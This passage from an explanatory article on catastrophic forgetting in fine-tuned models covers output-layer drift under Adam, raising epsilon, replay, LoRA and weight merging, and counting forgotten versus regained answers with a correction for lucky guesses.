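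The medical test has only 610 pairs. If the model labeled half of them as duplicates, a precision near 78% would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the drop is more convincing than the gain. The two runs also differed in length and gradient cap, and either could explain the different results.

Precision also depends on the similarity threshold, so some of the drop could come from a general shift in cosine similarities rather than a worse ranking of the pairs. Both tests measure duplicate detection, so the medical result concerns the same skill in another subject. It does not show whether the embeddings lost other information, such as the type of illness.

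### Forgetting in the output layer

Language models that generate text can also forget in their output layer, whose weight vectors for vocabulary tokens are often called output embeddings. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained English-centred and multilingual models on Korean text and measured how much their loss rose on English and code. They then repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time. If freezing a group reduces the rise, changes to that group contributed to the forgetting.

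Freezing the output-layer weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting the most, by 31 to 51% in five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the models learned Korean as well as they did without freezing. These weights mainly belong to tokens that are rare or absent in the new text. Freezing input embeddings with similarly small gradients made almost no difference, and freezing an equal number of weights in the layers between the input embeddings and the output layer reduced forgetting by 0.4 to 12.3%.

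The cross-entropy gradient explains why absent tokens move. For a context embedding h, the gradient for token t's vector is (pₜ − 1)h if t is the correct next token and pₜh otherwise, where pₜ is the probability the model gives it. A token that never occurs in the new data is never correct, so every step pushes its score down. The push is tiny, but Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's average gradient g by its typical size. For a constant gradient, the step is roughly

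η |g| / (|g| + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. A gradient of 10⁻⁷ therefore still produces 91% of a full step. If ε is 10⁻⁴, the same gradient produces 0.1% of one.

Han and colleagues used this as a remedy by raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone. In seven of eight models, with up to 12 billion parameters, the change removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting without reducing how much Korean the models learned. Han and colleagues report the eighth, a 160-million-parameter model, separately because its training collapsed at the usual learning rate. One other model was unstable and learned 7% less on average over six runs with the change, but the runs varied so much that this could be chance.

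The benefit depends on the vocabulary of the new data. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions, the same change reduced forgetting by only 6 to 15%. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which transform each token's embedding separately, reduced forgetting by 28 to 45% but also reduced learning by 4 to 15%. Some of the weights in those layers seem to both store old abilities and help the model learn the new task, so the trade-off is harder to avoid there, at least by freezing.

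This study measures the model's output, so it is not direct evidence about concepts in the embeddings. A drifting output vector can make a model worse at English even if the context embedding has not changed. This would be readout misalignment in reverse, because the readout moves instead of the feature. Text-embedding models trained contrastively normally have no vocabulary layer, so this mechanism does not apply to them directly.

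### Replay, low-rank adaptation and merging

When Han and colleagues replayed old data as 1% of the training mix, forgetting fell by 28% in a Qwen model and 38% in an OLMo model. Combining replay with the higher ε reduced forgetting by 80% and 74%, respectively.

Replay may protect little beyond the material it includes. In one experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues trained CLIP on three datasets in sequence and at each step retrained it on all the data so far. This preserved the earlier datasets in the sequence slightly better than LDIFS did, but preserved datasets outside it much worse. A penalty on the embeddings, such as LDIFS, may therefore be safer than replay for a bystander concept that nobody has thought to include in the replay data.

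On Korean, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with a rank-16 adapter reduced the Qwen model's forgetting by 12%, but it also reduced learning by 27%. The higher ε reduced forgetting by 68% and increased learning by 5%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the adapter's protection to the output layer, which LoRA leaves frozen by default. When they also trained that layer, forgetting rose 23-fold.

Their adapter results come from one rank and two generative models. In Tonmoy's tests on the text encoder E5, LoRA preserved retrieval about as well as training all the weights did.

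Merging requires no further training. It averages the weights of the base model, θ₀, and the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

θ = αθ₀ + (1 − α)θ₁.

Mukhoti and colleagues chose the α that gave the best validation accuracy on the target, then repeated their probes. Merging reduced concept forgetting for every fine-tuning method they tried, but LDIFS remained the best with or without merging. Because α was chosen only for accuracy on the target, this is further evidence that some of the forgetting did not help the target.

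In language models, however, merging did not reliably reduce forgetting, as Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) report in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They scored answers to questions after much longer and more varied training, whereas the CLIP experiments used refitted probes after short runs on single datasets. Merging may work less well when the two models' weights differ greatly, or it may preserve information in the embeddings that the model doesn't use in its answers.

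### Counting losses and gains separately

A probe that scores the same before and after LDIFS could have become worse at one class and better at another. Harmon and colleagues compare answers question by question so that such changes don't cancel out. They count answers that change from right to wrong as forgetting and answers that change from wrong to right as backward transfer.

Lucky guesses inflate both counts in multiple-choice tests. If accuracy is a before training and a′ afterwards, and each question has k options, the expected share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck is

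(1 − a)(1 − a′) / (k − 1).

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly before fine-tuning. Afterward, it gets 15 of those 70 wrong and 15 of the other 30 right, so its average accuracy is unchanged. The formula subtracts three changes in each direction as luck, which leaves 12 questions forgotten and 12 gained.

Harmon and colleagues applied this to almost 30 combinations of models and training methods, using 12 public benchmarks.

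| Training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate, more for mathematics | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, highest for culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Mostly low, moderate for knowledge, high for culture | Large in mathematics and logic |
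| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low |
| The same, with much more data | Mixed | Mixed |

Forgetting was milder than in many earlier experiments on sequential training, which suggests that common post-training recipes already avoid much of it. But the losses were uneven, and a model could improve at mathematics while losing cultural knowledge.

The correction assumes that a model either always picks the correct answer to a question or chooses evenly at random among the options. Harmon and colleagues also sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model that gives two options similar probabilities could change its answer without any training. Running the same model twice would show how many changes to expect from sampling alone.

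A model may also still encode an answer that was counted as lost. Some models specialised in code followed their answers to ordinary questions with program code, which made the answers hard to extract. Including examples in the prompt reduced this problem. Harmon and colleagues therefore treat their count as a measure of what a model can be prompted to answer, not everything it encodes.
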